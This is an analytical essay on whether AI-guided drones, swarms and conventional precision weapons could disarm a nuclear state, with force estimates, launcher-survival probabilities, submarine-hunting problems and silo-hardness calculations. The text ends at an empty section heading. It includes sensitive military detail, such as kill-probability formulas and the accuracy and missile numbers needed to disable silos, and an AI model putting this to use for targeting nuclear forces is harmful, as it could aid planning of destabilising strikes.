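# Autonomous Weapons and Nuclear Stability: Could Conventional Strikes Disarm a Nuclear State?

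## How states keep their nuclear missiles safe from a first strike

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive the attack, so the large nuclear powers have built their forces to survive one. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already come under attack. For decades, only nuclear weapons seemed capable of preventing a second strike. Some analysts now fear that conventional (non-nuclear) weapons could do so too, above all drones and precision munitions (missiles, bombs and shells accurate enough to hit a single chosen object) guided by artificial intelligence. Whether that fear is justified depends first on what protects the missiles today.

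### Why a second strike deters

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 nuclear missiles, and each missile can destroy a city. If A attacks first and destroys 90 of B's missiles, B can still destroy ten of A's cities. Hardly any dispute is worth that to A, so A does not attack. Now suppose A could destroy all 100. A could then attack, or threaten to, with little fear of retaliation. B's leaders would know this, and in a serious confrontation they would have a reason to fire while they still had missiles. A's leaders, expecting that, would have another reason to strike first. Both countries can have these reasons to strike first even if neither wants a war.

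Destroying every missile is much harder than the averages suggest. If A fires one shot at each of B's 100 missiles, and each shot has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target independently of the others, ten missiles survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Even at 99 per cent per shot, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent. A single strike that stopped launch orders from reaching any of the missiles would break the assumption of independence, so the command system (the leaders, command posts, communications and warning sensors that control nuclear forces) matters as much as the missiles do.

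A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate seriously. It need not destroy every weapon, since an attacker with good missile defences might accept that a few would survive. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new military technologies, describe strategic stability as the condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. The term usually also covers arms racing. If B responded to its weakness by building 200 more missiles, A might think B was preparing to attack, and so build more missiles too. Crisis stability is a narrower concept that concerns whether either side has an incentive to strike first during a confrontation.

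### Hardening, hiding and launching early

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are land-based missiles with a range above about 5,500 kilometres. Many of them stand in silos, underground shafts of concrete and steel with a heavy door on top. The enemy knows where the silos are, so builders make them strong and space them far enough apart that one nuclear warhead cannot destroy two. An attacker therefore has to use at least one accurate warhead on each silo. Trinkunas and Lin note that strategists generally thought only nuclear weapons could attack an opponent's nuclear forces, and that this contributed to stability. Some states add active defences. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual estimate by the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), describes new air defences and remotely operated guns around Russia's upgraded silos.

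A mobile launcher is a large vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. It has little armour, so its safety depends on the enemy not knowing where it is when it attacks. Launchers parked in their garrisons lack that safety, so their crews have to drive them out and disperse them, which takes some warning and a decision by the leadership. Russia has given at least five of its mobile missile divisions a laser system called Peresvet, and Kristensen and colleagues think one of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites while the launchers move.

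The remaining method, launch on warning, is to fire before the attack lands. Satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, ground radars confirm the attack, and leaders decide whether to launch while the enemy warheads are still in flight. An ICBM takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and detection and confirmation use up part of that time. Russia and the United States both require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before they would authorise a launch. China appears to be building a similar system. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. They estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide, nearly all American or Russian, are on missiles at high alert.

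Launch on warning makes even vulnerable silos hard to exploit, because the missiles may be gone before the attack arrives. However, a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and the policy doesn't protect against an attack that the sensors miss.

States also put nuclear weapons on submarines and bombers so that losing their land-based missiles would not disarm them. A submarine at sea is much harder to find than anything on land, and most strategists regard it as the safest place for a nuclear weapon, but a submarine in port loses this advantage. Bombers can take off on warning and, unlike ballistic missiles, turn back if the warning was false. But parked aircraft are easy to damage. Russia had about 67 strategic bombers before 2025 and about 60 after that year's Ukrainian drone attacks.

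### American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

The United States has 400 ICBMs, all in silos and each carrying one warhead. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 970 further warheads on submarine missiles and 300 at American bomber bases, plus about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe. Russia has about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs, and well over half of them are mobile. The table leaves out shorter-range nuclear weapons, except that China's land-based total includes about 100 warheads for the intermediate-range DF-26 missile.

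| Early 2026, estimates | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 launchers, many possibly empty |
| Mobile ICBMs | 0 | 198 | 132 launchers |
| Warheads for land-based missiles | 400 | 892 | 509 |
| Warheads for submarine missiles | 970 | 704 | 72 |
| Warheads for strategic bombers | 300 | 200 | 20 |

The warhead figures in the last column are only loosely comparable. The American and Russian figures cover deployed weapons, meaning those on missiles or at bomber bases, while the Chinese figures cover all warheads assigned to each type of force. China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps 34 were deployed in January 2026.

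Even so, the countries differ greatly in how much they depend on land-based missiles. About 24 per cent of America's deployed strategic warheads are on ICBMs, against almost exactly half of Russia's. The Congressional Research Service (2026) states that Russia deploys the majority of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, probably because it doesn't count bomber weapons. Neither country normally loads nuclear weapons onto its aircraft, and without the 200 Russian bomber weapons, the ICBM share rises to 56 per cent. About 82 per cent of China's whole stockpile of 620 warheads is for land-based missiles of various kinds.

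Russian ICBMs also carry an average of about 2.75 warheads each, compared with one on each American missile, so Russia would lose more warheads with each missile destroyed. If an attack somehow destroyed every land-based missile and nothing else, the United States would keep about three quarters of its deployed strategic warheads and Russia about half. China would have to rely on the roughly 92 warheads assigned to its submarines and bombers, if it could load them in time.

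Russia and China rely heavily on land-based missiles partly because of geography. Both have large interiors in which to scatter silos and launchers, while their submarines have to reach the open ocean through waters that American and allied navies watch closely. Institutions also matter, since Russia has a separate military service, the Strategic Rocket Forces, for its ICBMs alone. China's sea-based force is still small, with six submarines, and its current submarine missile entered service only in 2022.

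None of these numbers is official. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia's last declaration under it dates from September 2022 (1,549 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules). The Russian silo figure is the least certain because it includes about 40 heavy SS-18 missiles, a type that entered service in 1988, and some specialists doubt that these still work. Without them, Russia would depend even more on its mobile launchers.

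### Drones, autonomous weapons and swarms

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft in this context. In the simplest kind of drone attack, a pilot watches the video feed, picks a target and steers the drone into it. An autonomous weapon, which can be a drone or a missile, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Even an attack with a thousand drones isn't necessarily autonomous, because each drone can have a human pilot.

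Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, defines a drone swarm as several uncrewed platforms that share an objective and autonomously change their behaviour based on communication with one another. Kallenborn uses "drones en masse" for drones that people coordinate, either live or by programming routes in advance. Human attention limits how many separate drones a team can direct at once, whereas a swarm can in principle grow larger and reassign the work of lost drones. But a defender can break up a swarm by jamming the links between its drones. The same jamming has no effect on drones that don't communicate with one another.

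Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) lists "swarm" among the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, because people routinely apply it to Russia's mass raids with Shahed attack drones. Large numbers of drones are formidable even when they don't operate as a swarm. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million small piloted drones a year by 2025, and Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 a month. A swarm also need not be an autonomous weapon, since its drones may divide up the work among themselves and still wait for a person to approve the strike.

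### What AI does in a strike

"AI-guided" can refer to several separate jobs:

- sorting sensor data, which means going through satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals to find the few that deserve attention;
- recognising a target, often in the drone's own camera image during the last stretch of flight, when jamming may have cut the link to the pilot;
- navigating without satellite signals, for example by comparing the ground below with a stored map;
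- coordinating many weapons, so that they arrive in a useful order and cover for losses;
- planning, that is, choosing routes, timing and the mix of weapons before launch.

Good performance at one of these tasks is poor evidence of good performance at the others. A drone that navigates well under jamming still needs its target's location. Silos are easy to locate because they do not move, but locating a mobile launcher is nearly the whole problem. It depends mostly on sorting sensor data, which happens far from any drone. Trinkunas and Lin write that the combination of widespread sensors, AI processing and precision weapons "may" put mobile nuclear forces at risk. Their claim is about these technologies working together, so evidence that one of them works does not establish it.

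### What swarms have done in combat

The best-documented combat swarms are Ukrainian and use software from the company Swarmer. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that operations typically used three drones and sometimes as many as eight, while tests used up to 25. Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines and later to strike Russian personnel, equipment and infrastructure. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* explains that a reconnaissance drone maps the route and the bomber drones' software sets the order of attack. The operator chooses the target area and authorises the attack. The Decoder reports that if one drone fails, the others take over its tasks.

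The clearest gain so far is in manpower. Defense One (2025) reports that the software cut the team for a drone mission from nine people to three. But swarming drones cost more than ordinary ones, and at one stage they exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network.

Most of the combat missions attributed to Swarmer's software were probably not swarm attacks. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports more than 100,000 combat missions with the company's technology since April 2024. But in 2025, when Swarmer's founder was already citing more than 70,000 operations, press reports put the combat uses of its swarms at just over 100. The larger totals evidently count every mission that used the software.

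Group control has since spread to more routine work. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly without GPS along routes calculated for the whole group. An operator takes manual control of each drone in the final minutes. One battalion using the system doubled its deliveries within a month. By Kallenborn's definition, the group looks closer to a well-organised mass than to a swarm, because the ministry describes central route planning and does not describe the drones dividing tasks among themselves.

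Observers disagree about how developed drone swarms are. In *NATO Drones* (2026), Fink, a co-founder of Swarmer, and Westlake write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and urge NATO to follow quickly. LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою*, published in November 2026, still calls swarming the next step. Both can be right, because small swarms exist but these accounts record no combat use of large, adaptable ones. Mike Studeman, a former commander of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that true swarms were "probably a bridge too far today" for complex combat. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, said in the same article that a fixed site such as an airfield is an easier target for a swarm than a moving force, which has to be found again each time it moves. The drones that reached air bases deep inside Russia in Ukraine's June 2025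 attack still relied heavily on human direction.

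## The argument that drones and precision weapons could disarm a nuclear state

Russian writers were discussing a non-nuclear disarming strike long before anyone used a drone swarm in combat. Ivan Kapitanets, a retired admiral, described a scenario in a 2003 book on the navy in "sixth-generation" wars, a Russian term for wars fought mainly with precision weapons. The newspaper *Izvestia* published another in May 2007. Miasnikov (2013), a Russian arms-control specialist, presented both scenarios in *Counterforce Capabilities of Conventional Strategic Arms*, a lecture on why Russians worried about the survival of their nuclear forces. He was concerned about American cruise missiles, bombers and conventionally armed ballistic missiles.

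Part of the worry was that an attacker had fewer and fewer launchers to destroy. Miasnikov puts the Soviet Union's deployed missile launchers and bombers at about 2,500 in July 1991 and Russia's at about 810 in July 2009, with a projection of about 460 for 2020. Russia kept more than that, but the 592 that Kristensen and Korda count in January 2026 are still less than a quarter of the 1991 figure.

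### Miasnikov's two-step version

No missile defence could stop a full-scale Russian nuclear attack, and a conventional strike would probably miss some missiles. Miasnikov (2012), in *Strategic Conventional Weapons and Stability*, argued that the two might succeed together. The attacker would first use conventional weapons to reduce the Russian force, so missile defence would have to stop only the few missiles that Russia could still fire. On this view precision weapons are "the first line of missile defense", because they destroy missiles before launch.

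Miasnikov believed that Russian officials had this scenario in mind when they objected to American missile defences in Europe, although they rarely spelled it out. Anatoly Antonov, then head of the foreign ministry's disarmament department, came close in October 2007, when he told a NATO–Russia meeting that missile defence and strategic offensive weapons together could deliver a "first disarming strike". He also saw a link to prompt global strike, an American concept for hitting any point on earth within an hour. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia's leaders remain convinced that American missile defence could one day undermine their ability to retaliate.

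Strategists have generally regarded silo missiles with one warhead each as stabilising, because an attacker must use at least one nuclear warhead to destroy each missile. An attacker with conventional weapons would use none. Miasnikov concluded that single-warhead missiles lose this advantage if conventional weapons can disable silos, though specialists dispute whether they can.

### Adding autonomous systems

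In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) examined how autonomy might aid a disarming strike. Algorithms could search surveillance data for mobile launchers and submarines, and uncrewed vessels could follow or attack submarines. Horowitz and his colleagues doubted that these capabilities would make a disarming strike practical. They thought it more likely that governments would mistakenly believe such a strike had become practical.

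Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, was more worried. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson had argued that image-recognition software had too few pictures of missile launchers to tell them reliably from ordinary trucks. Kallenborn replied that human analysts could check the software's findings and other intelligence could narrow the search. The software also would not have to work every day, since an attacker needs only one "window of opportunity". Autonomous vehicles could then help carry out the strike, in numbers large enough to overwhelm the defences.

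Drone swarms might also help with missile defence. In *Drones of Mass Destruction*, published in War on the Rocks, Kallenborn and Bleek imagined 100,000 cheap drones forming a dome over a valuable target, so that any incoming missile would probably hit one. They left open whether such a light drone could damage a warhead or knock it off course.

The boldest version of the argument comes from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay on the next decade of AI. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the essay claims that superintelligent AI would use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. The commentary leaves open whether this would work.

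### The premises

These versions differ in their weapons and their timescales, but a successful disarming strike depends on the same five premises in all of them.

1. The attacker can find the missiles. It has to know where each launcher is when the weapons arrive, which is easy for silos and hard for vehicles. AI might sort sensor data fast enough to keep up with launchers as they move.
2. The attacker can destroy the missiles it finds, without using nuclear weapons. Launch vehicles are fragile and silos are not. AI might guide weapons more accurately on their final approach, and autonomy might let an attacker use far more of them at once.
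3. The attacker can do this before the defender launches. Most conventional weapons fly more slowly than ballistic missiles, which gives the defender more time. AI might coordinate the attack so that everything arrives together, or find software flaws that help to confuse the warning system.
4. The attacker can cope with submarines and bombers. AI might combine faint signals from many ocean sensors and steer underwater drones that keep following a submarine once they have found it.
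5. The attacker's leaders trust the result enough to try. AI might give them a fuller and more current picture of the enemy's forces, but they would then have to trust the AI as well.

Many versions of the argument include missile defence because it could make up for some failures in destroying missiles or hunting submarines, though not for a large failure.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) gives a similar list of requirements for a nuclear disarming strike, and adds that the attacker's leaders would have to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons, in an attack whose fallout might kill tens of millions of people. A conventional strike is technically harder but could be politically easier because it would not break this taboo, and this is much of what makes it frightening.

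The premises are also difficult to satisfy all at once. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale judges a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines are in unknown positions. But leaders have the least reason to take such a gamble in peacetime. They might have a reason in a serious crisis, but by then the launchers would probably have dispersed. Horowitz and colleagues similarly criticize optimistic counterforce studies for assuming that the attacker's sensors are all working and that the defender is not interfering with them. Those assumptions fit a surprise attack better than one that grows out of a conventional war.

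### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose a state has 150 launchers, and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average 7.5 launchers survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 2,200. If the state has only 20 launchers, one survives on average, and the chance that none does is about 36 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 20 survives | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 150 survives |
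|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | 1 in 7 million |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 86% |

An attacker would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to have an even chance of destroying all 150. If its chance against each were 95 per cent, doubling the defender's force to 300 would cut the odds of destroying them all from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 5 million. Kallenborn therefore recommends giving an attacker more to find, including decoys.

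A single figure like 95 per cent combines two tasks, finding a launcher and hitting it. Suppose the attacker finds each launcher with probability 0.9, and each weapon that it fires at a launcher it has found succeeds with probability 0.72. If it fires *n* weapons at each of these, the expected number of survivors is

150 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.28ⁿ)].

One weapon per launcher leaves about 53 surviving launchers, two leave about 26, and three leave about 18. Adding more weapons makes little difference. The number cannot fall below 15, because on average the attacker has failed to find 15 launchers and cannot aim at them.

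This is a serious problem for the version of the argument that relies on cheap drones. An attacker can send more drones at each target if they are cheap, but a third or fourth drone adds little, and a tenth adds almost nothing. Drones would help much more if they found more of the launchers. If the attacker found 99 per cent of them instead of 90, firing three weapons at each one found would leave only about five survivors.

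### When the errors are shared

The calculations so far treat the attack on each launcher as independent of the others. In a real attack, many of the errors would be shared, because the same software would examine all the images and the same kind of decoy might fool every drone. In an example Kallenborn gives from the defender's side, someone secretly changes the labels on the pictures used to train a recognition system, and every weapon that relies on it could then make the same mistakes.

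Shared errors can also help the attacker, though. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker's technology works as intended and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the defender has found a way to fool it, which cuts the chance of destroying each launcher to 59 per cent. The overall chance per launcher is still 95 per cent, so an average of 7.5 launchers still survive. But the chance of destroying all 150 is now about 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 2,200. If the defender has fooled the technology, more than 60 launchers survive on average.

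So the simple calculation can greatly understate the chance of complete success, and it also understates the chance of disaster for the attacker. The attacker would find it hard to tell which to expect, because it can't rehearse against the other side's real forces and countermeasures.

### How few survivors would still deter?

Horowitz and colleagues point out that a single missed weapon could destroy a city, so even a small chance of one surviving might deter an attack. Pimpale is less sure, because much depends on whether the attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two", and governments that are authoritarian or already at war may be more willing to. No one can measure in advance how much loss an attacker would accept, and it presumably varies with what is at stake.

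Missile defence affects how many surviving launchers the defender needs. Pimpale's figures for the American system are 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Suppose each of the 150 launchers carries three warheads, as Kristensen and colleagues estimate for Russia's main mobile missile. In a full attack, the interceptors would stop about 24 of the 450 warheads. If a conventional strike left 18 launchers with 54 warheads, about 30 warheads would get through. If it left seven or eight launchers, the Americans could fire two interceptors at nearly every warhead, and four or five would get through.

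This calculation illustrates Miasnikov's two-step scenario. Interceptors that could stop only about 5 per cent of a full attack could stop about 80 per cent of a very small one. Even then, the attacker would probably lose several cities. The calculation also overstates how well the defence would work, because it ignores decoys. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that systems which intercept missiles in mid-flight cannot tell decoys from warheads and so waste interceptors on decoys.

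Small arsenals are more exposed because fewer strikes have to succeed, the attacker can devote more sensors and weapons to each launcher, and its missile defences have fewer missiles to stop. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea, an obvious example, has about 60 warheads and no operational submarine-launched missiles. But it has more than 100 launchers for one medium-range missile alone, and many more for other missiles. Unless an attacker knew which ones had nuclear warheads, it would have to attack far more than 60 targets.

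Missile defence might be expensive even against a small arsenal. The LessWrong essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single Hwasong-18, a North Korean long-range missile, because most of the interceptors would be over other parts of the world at launch.

Stockpile size alone doesn't determine whether a state can be disarmed, either. The United Kingdom has fewer warheads than China and no land-based missiles, but it keeps one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads, so a strike on land targets could not disarm it.

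### The submarine objection

The main objection to any disarming strike against land-based missiles is that the victim's submarines would survive it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why submarines are hard to find in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, and the ocean distorts sound and is full of noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. The attacker would also have to find all of them at the same time.

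Drones would not make it easy to find and destroy missile submarines. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a navy has to detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, track it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have weak sensors and limited endurance, and they communicate slowly and over short distances. An attacker would therefore need a great many of them, and the submarine's own navy could jam, deceive or destroy them. Fewer sensors can cover a narrow passage, but the same countermeasures would make such passages less useful to an attacker than they appear.

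Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine would rule out any meaningful victory. Kristensen and Korda's figures imply smaller actual loads, about 64 warheads on each operational Russian submarine and 12 on each Chinese one.

One reply is that Russia and China depend less on submarines than the United States does. Miasnikov observed in 2012 that Americans had hardly debated the survival of their nuclear forces for almost twenty years, because they trusted their submarines. Russian and Chinese experts had no such confidence. Submarines now carry about 58 per cent of America's deployed strategic warheads and about 39 per cent of Russia's, though a separate estimate by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces implies about 36 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of China's total stockpile is for submarines.

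This explains why Moscow and Beijing worry more than Washington, but a strike on land targets alone would still not disarm Russia. One Russian submarine at sea carries more warheads than the 18 surviving launchers in the earlier example. Even if all 44 American interceptors were available and Russia used no decoys, about 40 of the submarine's 64 warheads would get through.

The objection is weaker for China. One submarine's twelve warheads would face three or four interceptors each, and on the same generous assumptions there is about an even chance that none would get through. It is also uncertain whether Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, although American officials have privately suggested that they may.

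Another reason for caution is that submarines have not always been able to hide from the navies searching for them. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

### Could a large lead in AI change the answer?

Some recent essays argue that rapid AI progress could decide this contest. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The paper presents this as an illustration of what governments are unprepared for, not as a forecast.

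Pimpale's forecast centres on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other side spends. Defence is a poor investment if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, but it becomes the better investment if AI reduces the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the rival has no such technology. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leading country could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and roughly 100,000 interceptors in space. The lagging country could build more missiles, but each might cost it more than the leader would pay to counter it.

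Pimpale's evidence, which is largely the accounts of two rocket companies, does not easily support the tenfold figure. Research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of the companies' spending. Even if AI eliminated those costs, total spending would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some savings there, because much of the price of a specialised part covers design and testing, but there is less evidence for them.

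Time is another difficulty. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build these systems once it had a sufficient lead, and puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The lead would have to grow a great deal, or the follower would have to respond slowly. Pimpale expects a lead to grow as AI speeds up AI research. But Winter-Levy thinks a rival is unlikely to do nothing in the meantime, since it could use decoys and jamming and protect its submarines with its own sensors.

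Moreover, Pimpale's strike is nuclear. A conventional attacker could use the same methods to find submarines and launchers, but conventional weapons might not destroy silos that nuclear warheads can. Only Aschenbrenner's drone attack is a direct conventional equivalent. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers a similar attack in which miniature drones set off small explosions that temporarily block missile launches. It concludes that the attack would probably not succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

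*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes very advanced AI and still considers it unlikely that strikes on its weapons alone would disarm a major power. It finds a combination of strikes and missile defence more plausible, much as Miasnikov did. It argues that China could probably protect its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has almost none, so it might eventually become vulnerable, though more through economic decline and political collapse than through a sudden attack. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

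Even if a country had a large lead, its leader would still have to decide to attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Good results in peacetime would only partly resolve that doubt, because once the attack began, the defender would disperse its forces and use countermeasures it had kept secret.

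## Conventional attack on missiles in hardened silos

Silos are the simplest case for testing the claim that an attacker could destroy nuclear missiles with conventional weapons, because the attacker already knows where the silos are. The attacker only has to disable the missile, but the missile stands in a shaft designed to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. No one has ever attacked a nuclear missile silo in war, so the figures in this dispute come from calculations.

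### What a silo has to survive

A nuclear explosion produces a violent pressure wave, heat and radiation, and a silo has to protect its missile from all of them. Engineers call this protection hardness. In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, a technical study from Princeton University, Snyder (2024) stresses that hardness means the missile could still launch after an attack. A silo has failed if its missile no longer works, even if its walls are intact.

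Analysts usually express a silo's hardness as the highest peak overpressure, or pressure above normal, that it can survive. For modern silos this is a few thousand pounds per square inch, very roughly 200 times atmospheric pressure. The measure is only a proxy, because how long the pressure lasts also matters. In Snyder's example, a silo might survive 1,000 pounds per square inch from a 500-kiloton explosion but fail under the same peak pressure from a one-megaton explosion, because the larger explosion sustains the pressure for longer.

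Silos have been vulnerable to accurate nuclear warheads for decades. Americans argued about this through the 1970s, and Snyder writes that the debate was "mostly resolved by doing nothing", since losing the silos would not have meant losing the whole arsenal. In 1976 Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first strategic arms agreement with Moscow, calculated that a Soviet first strike could soon threaten America's land-based missiles. His formulas were standard and are still in use, but critics quickly found that he had left out important factors, and it later turned out that Americans had overestimated the Soviet missiles. Current claims about conventional weapons call for similar caution because they also depend heavily on assumptions about accuracy and reliability.

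### Accuracy, explosive power and penetration

The standard measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the shots land. If *C* is this radius, and *R* is the greatest distance at which the explosion would still disable the target, then the chance that one shot succeeds is

1 − 0.5^[(*R*/*C*)²].

When *R* and *C* are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If *R* is twice *C*, it rises to 94 per cent, and if *R* is half *C*, it falls to 16 per cent.

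For nuclear explosions, *R* grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power, so doubling *R* takes eight times the power. Halving the error *C* has the same effect on the result. Accuracy therefore matters more than explosive power even for nuclear weapons, and conventional weapons need much more of it. A 100-kiloton warhead releases as much energy as 100 million kilograms of TNT, while a typical cruise missile carries a warhead of about 450 kilograms. The ratio is about 220,000 to one, and its cube root is about 60. By this rule, if a nuclear warhead had to be accurate to 120 metres, the cruise missile would have to be accurate to 2 metres.

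Even that comparison overstates the conventional weapon's effect. Its pressure wave is much shorter than a nuclear weapon's, so the same peak pressure does less damage, and measurements very close to a conventional explosion are highly uncertain. Snyder concludes that the overpressure rule can't be applied to conventional weapons. A bomb that explodes on the surface loses much of its energy to the air, so a conventional weapon can make up for some of its missing power by burying itself before it explodes. A nuclear weapon has enough energy to destroy a silo without penetrating anything.

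The conventional weapons in this debate vary greatly in size, and the heaviest is a 30,000-pound American penetrating bomb. *Masters of the Air* (Plesch and Galileo, 2024) includes it among the weapons that could "potentially" defeat some silos.

| Weapon | Approximate payload |
|---|---|
| Small piloted drone | 1–5 kg |
| Long-range attack drone of the Shahed type | 50–90 kg |
| Cruise missile | 450 kg |
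| Heaviest American penetrating bomb | 13,600 kg, less than a fifth of it explosive |
| 100-kiloton nuclear warhead | equivalent to 100,000,000 kg of TNT |

A small drone can hit a chosen point at least as precisely as a cruise missile, but its few kilograms of explosive do very little to a hardened silo. Using many drones doesn't solve this, because a hundred small explosions one after another don't have the effect of one explosion a hundred times larger. Galileo's later essay, *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, suggests that repeated conventional strikes could make a silo fail by "exploiting overpressure thresholds", and cites Snyder in support. But Snyder's study rejects overpressure as a basis for judging conventional explosions. Even if Galileo is right, the essay is about repeated strikes by missiles, which carry at least 90 times as much as a small drone.

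The heavy bomb has the opposite problem, because the United States can deliver only a few at once. Only the B-2 bomber carries it operationally, and the United States has about 20 B-2s, which carry two bombs each. The whole fleet could carry about 40 bombs, while Russia has about 126 silo missiles. Each bomber would also have to fly close to its target through Russian air defences. The cruise missile therefore matters most in this argument, because the United States has bought thousands of them and can fire them from a long way off.

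### The case that cruise missiles are enough

Miasnikov wrote that a counterforce weapon needs precision, enough destructive power, long range, and either a short flight time or a good chance of escaping detection. He was replying in part to the American analyst Dennis Gormley, who had argued in 2009 that the Tomahawk, the US Navy's main cruise missile, had warheads that could not effectively disable a silo and too short a range to reach every Russian silo.

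Miasnikov answered that it was difficult to prove either that such missiles threatened silos or that they did not. In his own calculation, he assumed that a precise enough hit would disable a silo, so the number of missiles needed depended heavily on accuracy. If half of the missiles land within three metres of the aim point, two are enough for a 90 per cent chance of disabling a silo. If half land within ten metres, the attacker needs 17 for the same chance.

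Those figures imply that an attacker would need roughly 250 missiles for Russia's silos in the first case and more than 2,100 in the second. The United States could plausibly devote 250 cruise missiles to such an attack. It would be much harder to find 2,100, and enough ships and aircraft within range to launch them all at about the same time. A difference of a few metres in accuracy therefore determines whether Russian planners have to take the threat seriously or could almost ignore it.

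A later study by Snyder strengthened the case. According to published figures, American cruise missiles are accurate to within three metres. For two types, the Tomahawk and the air-launched JASSM, Snyder calculates that each shot has a chance of success typically well above 90 per cent, about the same as for American nuclear ballistic missiles. The journal has since corrected errors in the article, and the corrected version retains this conclusion.

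Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, reaches a similar result for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and would give the defender less time to react. They too could be as effective as nuclear missiles against silos, but only if they achieve the accuracy their designers are aiming for, which is difficult at such speeds. Snyder is less impressed by hypersonic weapons because they would need the explosive power of today's slower missiles to be as lethal without a direct hit. Snyder also doubts that faster missiles are necessarily more destabilising.

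Snyder's figure depends only on accuracy and on how close the explosion has to be, so it assumes that the missile reaches the silo and works properly. If 95 per cent of such missiles succeed, but air defences, jamming and mechanical failures stop 30 per cent of those launched, each missile's overall chance of destroying its silo falls to about 67 per cent. About 42 of Russia's 126 silo missiles would then survive an attack with one missile per silo, and about 14 would survive an attack with two. An attacker could accept that if it only wanted to weaken the Russian force, but not if it wanted to disarm it.

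### Could the missile fail while the silo stands?

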